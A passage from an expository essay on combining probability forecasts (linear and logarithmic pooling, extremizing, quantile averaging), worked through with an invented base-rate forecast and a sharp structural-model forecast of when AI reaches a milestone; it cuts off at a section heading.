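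The two forecasts can also overlap. A base-rate forecast assumes so little that it is hard to say what would make it false, and a careful one already includes some chance that the sharp model is right. The formula requires the probabilities that hold if the sharp model is wrong. If 5% of the broad forecast's probability stands for worlds where the sharp model is right, removing those worlds lowers its five-year figure from 6.8% to 2.4%. The equal-weight pool falls only from 48% to 46%.

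Statisticians who do this formally use Bayesian model averaging, a linear pool that weights each model by the probability that it is true, given the data. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, point out that as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to one model even when every model is wrong, and that forecasters almost never have a true model on their list.

If no forecast is right, the weights need another meaning. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) interprets the linear pool as the most central compromise between the forecasts, and a weight as how much a forecast counts in it. For a yes-or-no question with forecasts *p* and *r*, the weighted average is the compromise *c* that minimises w(p − c)² + (1 − w)(r − c)². The paper proves the same result for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier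 score and its counterparts for whole distributions. The log score is outside this family, and its distance between two forecasts depends on the direction in which it is measured. The linear pool is the most central choice in one direction, and the logarithmic pool is in the other.

Dietrich and List are more critical of averaging probabilities, which they think can fairly represent a group's opinions but does not make good use of the evidence behind them. This objection matters here because someone asking when AI will reach a milestone usually wants the best estimate of the date rather than fairness to the forecasters.

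### The invented pair at equal weights

| | Broad forecast | Sharp forecast | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 6.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Median | 30 years | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 90% quantile | 140 years | 5.0 years | 82 years |
| Arrival within 2 years | 1.2% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 6.8% | 89.9% | 48% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 18.0% | 99.9% | 59% |
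| Arrival within 20 years | 36.8% | over 99.99% | 68% |
| Arrival within 50 years | 66.5% | over 99.99% | 83% |

The sharp forecast determines the pool's early quantiles, and the broad forecast determines its late ones. The pool's 10% quantile falls at about the sharp forecast's 20% quantile, because the broad forecast puts almost no probability before that date. The pool's 90% quantile is the broad forecast's 80% quantile, because the sharp forecast puts all its probability on dates decades earlier.

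The median is much more sensitive to the weights than the table suggests. It is 4.2 years with 60% of the weight on the sharp forecast, 9.5 years with 40%, and 15 years with 30%. The sharp forecast has almost no probability left to add after about year six, so the pooled cumulative probability rises slowly from then on and can take a long time to reach 50% if it hasn't already. People who pool forecasts like these would do better to report the chance of arrival by a few fixed dates, because those probabilities change linearly with the weights.

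Plotted against the logarithm of time, the pool's density has a tall hump at 3 years and a wide one, about a third as high, at 30 years. Between them, the density is lowest at about 9 years. The average of the two forecasts' log dates corresponds to 9.5 years, so a forecaster who reported only that average would pick a point near the lowest density between the humps. Wang and colleagues note that a linear pool can have several humps even when every component is a bell curve.

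The later hump disappears when the density is plotted on a linear time axis, because its probability is spread over so many years. The density peaks before year three, drops steeply until about year ten, and then declines slowly, from 1.1% a year at year ten to 0.55% a year at year thirty.

The dip between "soon" and "much later" makes sense if the forecaster believes the sharp model either works or fails outright. But the model could also be roughly right and predict arrival too early by a factor of two or three, for instance because chips or experiments turn out to be a bottleneck. Arrival would then be six to nine years away, where both forecasts give little probability. The pool gives only 11% to arrival between years five and ten, and changing the weights cannot raise this above 11.2%, the higher of the two forecasts' figures.

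### Disagreement adds width

Wang and colleagues give the formula for the variance of a linear pool, where forecast *i* has weight *w_i*, mean *μ_i* and variance *σ_i²*, and *μ* is the pool's mean:

variance of the pool = Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)².

We can see why by drawing a date from the pool in two steps, first picking a forecast at random according to the weights and then drawing a date from it. The date's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its own forecast's mean plus that mean's deviation from the overall mean. When we square this sum and average, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves the two terms above. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), a study of economists' survey forecasts, calls them "average individual uncertainty" and "disagreement".

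The pooled variance for the invented pair is easiest to calculate in log years. The two variances are 1.2² = 1.44 and 0.4² = 0.16, which average 0.80. The means are ln 30 = 3.40 and ln 3 = 1.10, each 1.15 from the midpoint, so their disagreement adds 1.15² = 1.33. The total is 2.13, which gives the pool a standard deviation of 1.46. This is wider than the broad forecast's 1.2, even though half of the pool's weight is on a very narrow forecast. The ratio of the 90% quantile to the 10% quantile is 39 for the pool, compared with 22 for the broad forecast.

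With these two widths and equal weights, the pool is wider than the broad forecast whenever the medians differ by a factor of more than about five. The pool's log variance, 0.80 + d²/4, equals the broad forecast's, 1.44, when the distance d between the log medians is 1.6, and e^1.6 is 4.95.

Measured in years, though, the pool is narrower than the broad forecast, with a standard deviation of about 83 years against 111. Most of the broad forecast's variance comes from its long tail of very late dates, and pooling halves the probability in that tail. Anyone who calls a pool "wide" should therefore say on which scale.

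The variance also doesn't show where the pool's width comes from. A single lognormal with the pool's mean and standard deviation in log years would give a 33% chance of arrival within five years, while the pool gives 48%. A planner who was given only the mean and standard deviation and assumed a lognormal would underestimate that chance by 15 percentage points.

Krüger extends the formula to all scoring rules, so that the pool's uncertainty equals the forecasts' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. Krüger also proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident.

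### What the rule guarantees

By definition, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasts give to that event. One practical benefit, which Dietrich and List point out, is that nobody can shift the pooled chance of snow by adding a question about hail.

Averaging is nearly the only rule with this property. Suppose a rule uses some function G to turn the forecasts' probabilities for an event into a pooled one. "Within ten years" splits into "within five years" and "between years five and ten", so adding the probabilities of the two parts and then applying G must give the same result as applying G to each part and then adding. Any nonnegative function that does this for all inputs is a weighted sum. If the rule must also leave a forecast unchanged when everyone agrees on it, the weights must add to one. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved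 this for cases with more than two possible outcomes.

The weights therefore have to be the same for every event. Suppose a forecaster trusts a structural model more about the next few years and base rates more about later decades, and so gives the sharp forecast a weight of 0.8 for "within five years" and 0.2 for "within twenty years". The pooled chances are then 73% and 49%, which is impossible because arrival within five years cannot be more likely than arrival within twenty. Dietrich and List regard the fixed weights as a drawback, because experts are rarely equally good at every question.

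The pooled chance that the milestone is still unreached at year *t* is at least as large as each forecast's chance multiplied by its weight, because the pool adds these weighted chances and none is negative. The broad forecast gives a 33.5% chance that the milestone is still unreached after fifty years, so the equal-weight pool gives at least 16.8%. If a forecast gives a 20% chance that AI never reaches the milestone, an equal-weight pool gives at least 10%, however confident the other forecast is.

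The same argument works for any event, and for densities, so with equal weights the pool's log score is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, below that of the better forecast. If the milestone has not arrived within ten years, the sharp forecast scores −6.64, the broad one −0.20 and the pool −0.89.

Krüger shows a stronger result for the Brier score, under which the pool beats the weighted average of its components' scores by exactly the amount of their disagreement, whatever happens. For arrival within five years, that amount is a quarter of the squared difference between the two probabilities, or 0.25 × (0.899 − 0.068)² = 0.173. The two forecasts' penalties average 0.440 if AI reaches the milestone in time and 0.407 if it does not, while the pool's penalties are 0.267 and 0.234. The better of the two forecasts beats the pool either way, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be.

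### The case for averaging probabilities

The main alternative to averaging probabilities is averaging log odds. If one expert puts an event at 1% and another at 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5% and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. AlexMennen, a LessWrong user, argues against averaging log odds in the post *Average probabilities, not log odds*.

AlexMennen starts from the requirement that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add to one when the outcomes cover every possibility. Three experts consider outcomes A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry each outcome should get a third, which is what averaging the probabilities gives. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives 32.5% each, which leaves about 2.5% unassigned. Commenters replied that one can rescale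 the three numbers to add to one. AlexMennen objected that the pooled chance of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. This is a serious problem for a forecast over many possible dates, but it doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question.

AlexMennen claims that averaging probabilities is right when one of the forecasts is roughly correct and we do not know which, and that averaging log odds is never right. The first claim follows from the law of total probability. A commenter gave a counterexample to the second by simulating an event whose probability drifts as news arrives, with each expert seeing the current value at one random moment. Every expert is calibrated, but those who looked later know more and tend to give more extreme numbers. Averaging log odds gives those experts more influence, and it did better in the simulation. AlexMennen conceded that it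 outperformed "for compelling reasons" and later retracted the post's description of averaging log odds as "senseless", because the method had done well in practice.

Another premise is that extreme probabilities deserve no special influence. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion. This seems to discard information, but AlexMennen answers that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. For example, about one in a million is the ordinary probability for any particular sequence of twenty coin flips, and 10% would be a remarkable claim. An unreliable source can also move an average of log odds without limit, but it can move an average of probabilities by no more than its weight. For the invented pair, raising the sharp forecast's ten-year figure from 99.87% to 99.9999% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the pooled probability.

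A commenter offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and only the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The numbers are about the same in both stories, so no formula that uses only the numbers can give a good answer in both.

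AlexMennen's last premise is that decisions depend on probabilities, not on log odds. The expected benefit of a precaution is proportional to the probability of the harm. If one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and another at one in a billion, the chance that the first is right should dominate the decision. This argument is persuasive for the ministry, which has to weigh the cost of a regulator against the chance of needing one.

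The post also makes an exception for experts who hold independent evidence. If the starting probability is 50% and two experts with separate evidence both move to 25%, the combined answer is 10%, whereas any average of their forecasts would be 25%. From a starting probability of 10%, the same two reports would combine to 50%. This exception does not fit a base-rate forecast and a structural model well, because the base rate is closer to a starting probability and the model is an attempt to improve on it with specific evidence. If we fully trusted the model, we would use its sharp forecast alone. We average only because we doubt the model, and averaging probabilities is easiest to defend in that situation.

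### Pooling before and after the evidence

The best-known objection to the linear pool is about updating on new evidence. Suppose five years pass without AI reaching the milestone, and we want the probability that it will do so in the next five.

Given no arrival by year five, the chance of arrival by year ten depends on whether we pool the forecasts before or after updating them. The equal-weight pool gave 48.3% to arrival within five years and 58.9% to arrival within ten, so updating the pool gives (58.9 − 48.3) / (100 − 48.3), or about 20%. If we instead update each forecast first, the sharp one gives 98.7% and the broad one gives 12.0%, for an equal-weight average of 55%.

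Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) sets out a theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. With fixed weights, averaging the forecasts and then updating on evidence gives the same answer as updating first and then averaging only if one forecast has all the weight, the forecasts agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the event's probability after updating. None of these conditions holds here. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

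The reply is that the weights should have changed with the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a particular horse won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then read that the horse won. Daniel now has the better track record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. In the AI example, the sharp forecast gave only a 10.1% chance to what happened, and the broad forecast gave 93.2%. If we multiply each weight by the probability its forecast gave to the evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1, the sharp forecast's weight falls from 50% to 9.8%. The average of the updated forecasts is then 0.098 × 98.7% + 0.902 × 12.0%, or about 20%, the same as averaging first and then updating.

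The changing weights also explain why the linear pool can link milestones that every forecaster considers independent. Suppose both forecasters treat two milestones as independent, and each gives both milestones its five-year probability from above. The pool gives each milestone a 48% chance, but if AI reaches one, the pooled chance of the other rises to 84%. Elkin and Pettigrew count this as a defect, because bettors could exploit a group whose pooled probabilities contradict a judgement that all its members share. Dietrich and List doubt that every such judgement is worth preserving. If each weight is the chance that its forecast is right, the pooled chance should rise, because reaching one milestone is evidence for the sharp forecast.

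So the reply works when the weights are probabilities of being right. It is much weaker for someone who chose equal weights as a fair compromise between two camps, because the compromise remains fair even if one camp turns out to be wrong. Anyone who pools for that reason has to decide whether to do it before or after the evidence arrives, and in this example the choice moves the answer from 20% to 55%.

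## Averaging the log odds

Averaging log odds instead of probabilities can remove the choice between pooling before and after the evidence. For a yes-or-no question with forecasts *p_i* and weights *w_i* that add up to one, the logarithmic pool is the probability *p* that satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_i ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

Averaging the log odds is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers. For arrival within five years, the broad forecast's odds are 0.0726 and the sharp forecast's are 8.92. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of their product, 0.80, which is a probability of 45%. The linear pool gave nearly the same probability, 48%. At ten years the two rules differ widely. The forecasts are 18% and 99.87%, so the linear pool gives 59%. Their log odds are −1.5 and +6.6,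 which average to about +2.6, a probability of 93%.

### Pooling a whole distribution

For a forecast spread over many dates, the usual version pools the densities:

f_pool(t) = c × f_sharp(t)^w × f_broad(t)^(1 − w),

where *c* rescales the result so that the total probability is one. Up to that constant, this is a weighted average of log densities, as *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes. But a forecaster could instead ask a separate yes-or-no question for every date, "has the milestone arrived by year *t*?", and average the log odds each time. That also produces a proper cumulative curve, because the pooled odds can only rise as the two forecasts' odds rise. It is a different curve, however. With equal weights, the invented pair gives:

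| | Linear pool | Pooling densities | Pooling odds date by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 2.1 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| Median | 5.3 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 90% quantile | 82 years | 7.5 years | 9.3 years |
| Arrival within 2 years | 8.4% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Arrival within 5 years | 48% | 70% | 45% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 59% | 97% | 93% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 68% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

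The gap between 45% and 70% at five years comes from how finely each method divides the future. The date-by-date method has only two outcomes, "by year five" and "later". The geometric mean of the two forecasts' probabilities is 24.7% for the first outcome and 30.7% for the second, which gives a pooled probability of 24.7 / (24.7 + 30.7), or 45%. Pooling densities splits "later" into individual dates. The broad forecast spreads its later probability over a century, while the sharp forecast puts nearly all of its later probability in the next few years. On most later dates one of them is close to zero, so their geometric mean is too. Summed over the dates after year five, the geometric mean is only 10.2%, down from 30.7%. Before year five it hardly changes, falling from 24.7% to 23.7%. The pooled probability is therefore 23.7 / (23.7 + 10.2), or 70%.

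Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, stress that a geometric pool is defined only relative to a chosen partition, meaning a list of mutually exclusive outcomes that covers every possibility. Pooling date by date gives a 45% chance of arrival by year five and 93% by year ten, which implies 48% for arrival between those years. But the broad forecast gives that interval 11.2% and the sharp one 9.9%, and averaging their log odds for the interval itself gives 10.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises the same problem with three exclusive outcomes whose pooled probabilities don't add to 100%. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the geometric pool as lacking coherent marginalization, which the linear pool has.

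Pooling densities at least gives a planner one distribution to use for every question, and it puts 27% of the probability between years five and ten. The result is also the same whether we measure time in years or log years, provided the weights add to one.

With equal weights, the date-by-date median always matches the linear pool's. At the median of the date-by-date pool, the pooled odds are 1, so the two forecasts' odds multiply to 1:

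F_sharp / (1 − F_sharp) = (1 − F_broad) / F_broad.

With equal weights, averaging two forecasts' log odds gives 50% only at the date when F_sharp = 1 − F_broad. The plain average of the two probabilities is also 50% at that date, so the linear pool has the same median. For the invented pair, this happens at 5.3 years, when the sharp forecast is at 92.5% and the broad one at 7.5%. The medians match only with exactly two forecasts and equal weights. With 60% of the weight on the sharp forecast, the linear pool's median is 4.2 years, and the median from averaging the log odds date by date is 4.6 years.

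### Narrow forecasts count for more

Equal weights do not mean equal influence when we pool densities. In log years, *x* = ln *t*, both of the invented forecasts are bell curves, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola:

ln f_i(x) = constant − (x − ln m_i)² / (2 s_i²).

A weighted average of parabolas is another parabola, so the pool is also a bell curve. Collecting the terms in *x*² gives its spread, and finding the peak gives its center:

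1 / s² = Σ w_i / s_i²

ln m = s² × Σ (w_i / s_i²) ln m_i.

The precision, 1/*s*², is 6.25 for the sharp forecast and 0.69 for the broad one, a ratio of nine to one. Nominal weights of 50% each therefore give the sharp forecast 90% of the influence on the median. The pooled median is e^(0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 3.40), or 3.8 years, and the pooled *s* is 0.54. To give the two forecasts equal influence, we would have to give the broad one a nominal weight of 90%, which would raise the median to 9.5 years.

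The formula for *s* contains no medians, so the width of the pool does not depend on how far apart the forecasts are. If the broad forecast had a median of 300 years instead of 30, the pooled median would move from 3.8 years to 4.8, but the ratio of the 90% quantile to the 10% quantile would stay at 4.0. Unlike the linear pool, this pool does not widen when the forecasts conflict, so a planner who saw only the pooled curve could not tell that they did.

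The pool also has one hump where the linear pool had two. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes drawing prior distributions from language models, cites a proof that logarithmic pooling preserves log-concavity, a kind of single-peaked shape, whenever every component has it. The paper lists this as an advantage of the rule. A single hump is right if the forecasts differ because two people measured the same quantity with different errors, but it is misleading if one of them used a model that may not work.

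### When a confident forecast deserves its influence

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, support the rule with a simple example. If one expert puts an event at 0.1% and another at 50%, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. They argue that if the first expert is calibrated, a 0.1% forecast must rest on very strong evidence, while a 50% forecast gives no evidence either way, so the aggregate should be closer to 0.1% than to 50%.

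Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a more vivid version. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and reports a 0.04% chance for that bed and 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together, their reports imply that the monster is almost certainly under the third. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed 49.98%, because both experts gave it that number, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%.

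The invented pair of forecasts has the same pattern, which is why pooling log odds fills the dip between the two humps. The broad forecast gives little probability to the next two years, the sharp one gives almost none to anything beyond ten, and neither gives very little to the years in between. But the broad forecast gives the next two years only 1.2% because it spreads its probability over a century, which leaves very little for most short intervals. That low figure does not show that anyone has found evidence against an early date.

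The pooled forecast depends heavily on how well calibrated the sharp forecast is. Suppose that events the confident expert puts at 0.1% actually happen 10% of the time. If we correct the expert's forecast to 10% before averaging its log odds with those of the 50% forecast, the pooled odds are √(1/9 × 1), or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A linear pool of the original 0.1% and 50% forecasts gives about the same probability.

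The sharp forecast gives about one chance in a million that the milestone is still unreached after twenty years, and the broad forecast gives 63%. The linear pool gives 32%, and both forms of the logarithmic pool give about 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the sharp model is wrong, and that the broad forecast is right if it is. The chance of no arrival is then at least 0.05 × 63%, or 3.2%, which is more than twenty times the logarithmic pool's figure. So the logarithmic pool makes sense at the twenty-year mark only for someone who thinks the chance that the model is wrong is far below 5%. A user who chose equal weights probably thinks it is above 5%.

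If any forecast with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the pool gives it zero as well. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this veto as a benefit, because it is about agents that want to rule out outcomes they detest. For forecasts it is a serious defect. Suppose a base-rate forecaster gives "never" 40%, but a structural model gives it zero because its equations cannot produce a plateau. The pool would then give "never" zero, while an equal-weight linear pool of the two would give it 20%.

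Neyman and Roughgarden give an example of how badly a single mistake can hurt a logarithmic pool. An expert with half the weight gives a probability of e^−20, about two in a billion, to the outcome that happens, while the other expert gives it 50%. The logarithmic pool then gives it about e^−10, for a log score of −10, compared with −1.4 for the linear pool and −0.7 for the second expert alone. An adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by making the first forecast more extreme, and no later accuracy makes up for it. For this reason they prove their guarantees only for calibrated experts, with an extension to experts who never understate an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. A structural model that gives one in a million to something with a real chance of several percent falls far short of that condition.

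A forecaster who suspects that a forecast is exaggerated can shrink its log odds before using them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that if a source multiplies its true log odds by some factor *k*, a coefficient of 1/*k* on that source exactly corrects the exaggeration. If the sharp forecast exaggerates by a factor of three, its ten-year probability falls from 99.87% to 90%, and its five-year probability falls from 90% to 67%. Choosing *k* requires a track record, which long-range AI models mostly lack.

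### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose someone publishes a result that is four times as likely if the milestone is less than five years away as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by four. The broad forecast rises from 6.8% to 22.5% and the sharp one from 89.9% to 97.3%. Averaging their updated log odds gives 76%. If we pool first, the odds are 0.80, and multiplying by four gives 3.2, which is again 76%. The order doesn't matter because the factor of four enters the geometric mean twice, each time under a square root, and √4 × √4 = 4. The order does matter with the linear pool, which gives 79% if we pool first and 60% if we update first.

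The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether we update the forecasts before or after pooling them, a property called external Bayesianity, only if the weights add to one. With weights of one on each forecast, the pool would count the new result twice and multiply the odds by sixteen rather than four. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites Christian Genest's converse result that if a rule has this property and computes the pooled value of each outcome only from that outcome and the forecasts' values for it, the rule must be a logarithmic pool with weights that add to one.

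The passage of time is also evidence, because it rules out the dates that have gone by. If five years pass without the milestone, pooling densities gives an 88% chance of arrival in the next five years, whether we pool or update first. The date-by-date method gives 87% if we pool first and 76% if we update first. External Bayesianity applies only when the forecasters agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. They agree on this for each possible arrival date, but they disagree on how strongly five years without the milestone count against arrival by year ten.

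The 88% is worrying because the sharp forecast gave the five quiet years only a 10% chance. The linear pool accounts for such a failure by updating its weights, which, as *Combining Evidence* (2022) shows, become the probabilities that each source is right given the evidence. Critics on discussion forums object that the logarithmic pool's fixed weights freeze the experts' credibility. A forecaster could adjust the weights after each surprise, but then pooling before updating would no longer give the same answer as updating before pooling.

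Updating the weights matters a lot for the invented pair. If we cut the sharp forecast's weight to 9.8%, as Bayes' rule did for the linear pool, the logarithmic pool's chance of arrival in the next five years falls from 88% to 37%. External Bayesianity is attractive when the evidence doesn't bear on who forecasts well. But when people combine a base rate with a model because they are unsure whether the model works, each year without arrival is evidence about whether it does, so keeping the weights fixed would be a mistake.

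### Forecasts that start from the same place

Pettigrew and Weisberg ask how well pooling recovers evidence that other people hold but do not describe. In one example, two people share the same prior over the results of two coin tosses: a third each for two heads and two tails, and a sixth for each mixed sequence. One sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. Together, these observations mean the sequence was heads then tails. Averaging the two people's probabilities gives a third each to heads then tails, two heads and two tails. The logarithmic pool gives 100% to heads then tails.

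This result, which Pettigrew and Weisberg credit to Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart, holds for any shared prior over complete histories of the world. On the histories that neither person has ruled out, each posterior is the prior multiplied by a constant, so their geometric mean is too. Every other history has zero probability under at least one posterior, so it also has zero probability in the pool. That is correct here, because each person rules out only histories that conflict with what they have observed.

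Pettigrew and Weisberg think the result gives the rule only limited support, because it also holds for other rules, such as one based on the harmonic mean. And anyone who could report a probability for every possible history would find it easier to report the evidence itself.

In practice people share opinions about hypotheses, such as how biased a coin is. Suppose two people start with no view about the bias, and one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The linear pool has two humps, near 30% and 70%, though the combined evidence points to about 50%. The logarithmic pool is centered correctly, but because it gives each forecast an exponent of ½, it is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses instead of 100 in 200. With an exponent of 1 on each forecast, it would use all the data.

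That larger exponent counts evidence more than once when people pool repeatedly. Suppose two people each toss a coin once, pool, toss again and pool again. One gets heads then tails, and the other gets tails both times. With an exponent of 1, the second round counts the first round's tosses again, as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. An exponent of ½ gives the correct proportion. AI forecasters read each other's reports and revise between surveys, so they have often pooled their opinions informally several times before anybody averages them.

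### Counting the base rate once

A base rate can serve as the shared starting point in the same way. In log odds, a forecaster's final view is the prior plus the strength of the forecaster's evidence. Neyman therefore pools the movements away from the prior, not the final views:

ℓ_pool = ℓ_0 + Σ w_i (ℓ_i − ℓ_0),

where ℓ_0 is the log odds of the prior and ℓ_i those of forecaster *i*. If the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, weights of 1 are exactly right. If all of them saw the same evidence, the weights should add to one.

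Suppose the broad forecast is the prior, and the sharp model started from it and updated correctly. The sharp forecast then already includes the base rate, so the right probability of arrival within five years is the sharp forecast's 90%. Averaging the two log odds gives ½ℓ_0 + ½(ℓ_0 + evidence), or ℓ_0 plus half the evidence. According to the model, the evidence multiplies the odds by 123. Averaging reduces this factor to 11, which only distrust of the model could justify.

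If the model ignored the base rate and started from even odds, we should add the two log odds instead, which gives 39% for arrival within five years. The same two forecasts can therefore give 90%, 45% or 39%, depending on how the modeler treated the base rate, so it is worth asking the modeler before pooling them.

Most structural models do something in between. They usually have no explicit prior over arrival dates, but their inputs contain history. A base-rate forecaster who has adjusted for the last decade of progress and a modeler who extrapolates the same decade are both using that decade. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. The shared decade triples them. The base-rate forecaster also has separate evidence that doubles the odds, and reports 40%. The modeler has separate evidence that triples them, and reports 50%. Counting everything once, the odds are (1/9) × 3 × 2 × 3 = 2,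 or 67%. The following table shows what other methods give:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the log odds | 45% |
| Multiply the odds, without correcting for the shared prior | 40% |
| Multiply the odds and divide out the 10% prior once | 86% |
| Also divide out the shared decade | 67% |

The second row counts the prior twice, an error Tammet and colleagues warn about, and this makes the answer too low because the prior was low. The third row corrects for that but counts the decade twice. Only the last row is right, but it requires knowing how much evidence the two forecasts share, which forecasters rarely report. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) treats the coefficient on each expert's log odds as a trust weight, which an aggregator who does not know the prior or the overlap should set lower to guard against counting either twice.

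### Extremizing

When forecasters hold partly separate evidence, any average of their forecasts will be too moderate. Neyman's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, so each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different tosses. The linear and logarithmic pools give 2/3 in both cases.

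Extremizing pushes the pooled forecast further from a starting point:

ℓ_pool = ℓ_0 + d × (average ℓ − ℓ_0).

A factor *d* of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a factor equal to the number of forecasters adds up all their evidence. In the coin example, the right factor is about 1.58. Adding all the evidence would give odds of 2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 80%, which is too high because both tosses are evidence about the same unknown bias, so they partly repeat each other.

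Many people extremize from 50%, by setting ℓ_0 to zero, and this has improved accuracy on real forecasting questions. For a rare event, though, it can move the forecast in the wrong direction. The equal-weight pool of the invented pair gives 45% for arrival within five years. Extremizing from 50% with a factor of 1.29 lowers that to 43%, because 45% is below 50%. Extremizing from the broad forecast's 6.8% with the same factor raises it to 62%, because 45% is far above 6.8%.

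The factor of 1.29 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. They consider *n* experts who estimate a number, and they look for the factor with the best guarantee when an adversary chooses how the experts' information overlaps. Their answer is

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1),

which is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3, or about 1.73. It stays well below *n* because it has to do tolerably well both when the experts' evidence is independent and when it is identical.

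They score a rule by how much it improves on the prior in squared error, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With two experts, plain averaging guarantees 70.6%, and no rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more. Extremizing away from a known prior guarantees 76.0%. In their example, three models forecast economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, for an average of 1.3%, and the historical average is 3%. Multiplying the average forecast's distance from the historical average by 1.42, their factor for three experts, gives a forecast of 0.6%.

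The guarantee requires diminishing returns, which means roughly that each expert's information is worth less the more of the others' information we already have. It can fail when pieces of evidence are useful only together. Neyman and Roughgarden describe two experts who each know one random bit, where the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert alone can only say 50%, but together they know the answer. Forecasts of AI progress may sometimes have the same problem. An expert on chip supply and an expert on how much computation a milestone needs may each have vague views about the date, while their combined knowledge would predict it fairly well. No formula that uses only their final probabilities can recover that combined knowledge. The result also concerns averages of estimates under squared error, so its factor applies to log odds only by analogy.

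Extremizing the average of a base rate and a model's forecast has a more basic problem when the base rate is also the starting point. Only the model's forecast differs from that point, so extremizing by a factor *d* puts a weight of *d*/2 on the model's log odds and the rest on the base rate's. A factor of 1.29 gives a logarithmic pool with 65% of the weight on the model, and a factor of 2 returns the model's forecast unchanged. Extremizing here only changes the model's weight, so it would be clearer to choose that weight directly.

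Extremizing makes more sense for several forecasters who each moved away from the same base rate for partly different reasons. The three AI Futures forecasters share a model, so their evidence overlaps heavily and the extremizing factor should be close to 1.

Extremizing whole densities needs even more care, because once the weights no longer add to one, the result depends on whether we measure density per year or per log year. Multiplying the invented pair's densities together, with a weight of 1 on each, gives a median of 3.3 years if we measure density per year and 3.8 if we measure it per log year. In both cases the pool's spread in log years is 0.38, slightly narrower than the sharp forecast's 0.40, although the other forecast covers more than a century.

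## Averaging dates and yearly hazards

Someone who hears "3 years" from one forecaster and "30 years" from another may simply average the dates. Quantile averaging does this for whole distributions. For each probability *u*, it takes the date at which each forecast's cumulative probability reaches *u* and averages those dates:

Q_pool(u) = w × Q_sharp(u) + (1 − w) × Q_broad(u).

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) compares the linear pool with quantile averaging on a plot of cumulative curves. If the curves are forecasts of an arrival date, the linear pool averages vertically, over the cumulative probabilities at each date, while quantile averaging averages horizontally, over the dates at each cumulative probability.

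With equal weights, the invented pair's medians of 3 and 30 years average 16.5 years. A forecaster could just as well average the logarithms of the years until arrival, which gives a median of 9.5 years, the geometric mean. A third option is to average speeds. Arrival in 3 years means covering a third of the remaining distance each year, and arrival in 30 years means covering a thirtieth. The average speed is 0.183 of the distance a year, which gives a median of 5.5 years.

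| | Linear pool | Averaging speeds | Averaging log years | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 4.1 years |
| Median | 5.3 years | 5.5 years | 9.5 years | 16.5 years |
| 90% quantile | 82 years | 9.7 years | 26 years | 72 years |
| Arrival within 5 years | 48% | 43% | 21% | 14% |
| Arrival within 10 years | 59% | 91% | 53% | 33% |
| Arrival within 20 years | 68% | 99.9% | 82% | 57% |

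The ministry planning a five-year regulator would get 43%, 21% or 14% from the same two forecasts and the same equal weights.

### Why the scale matters

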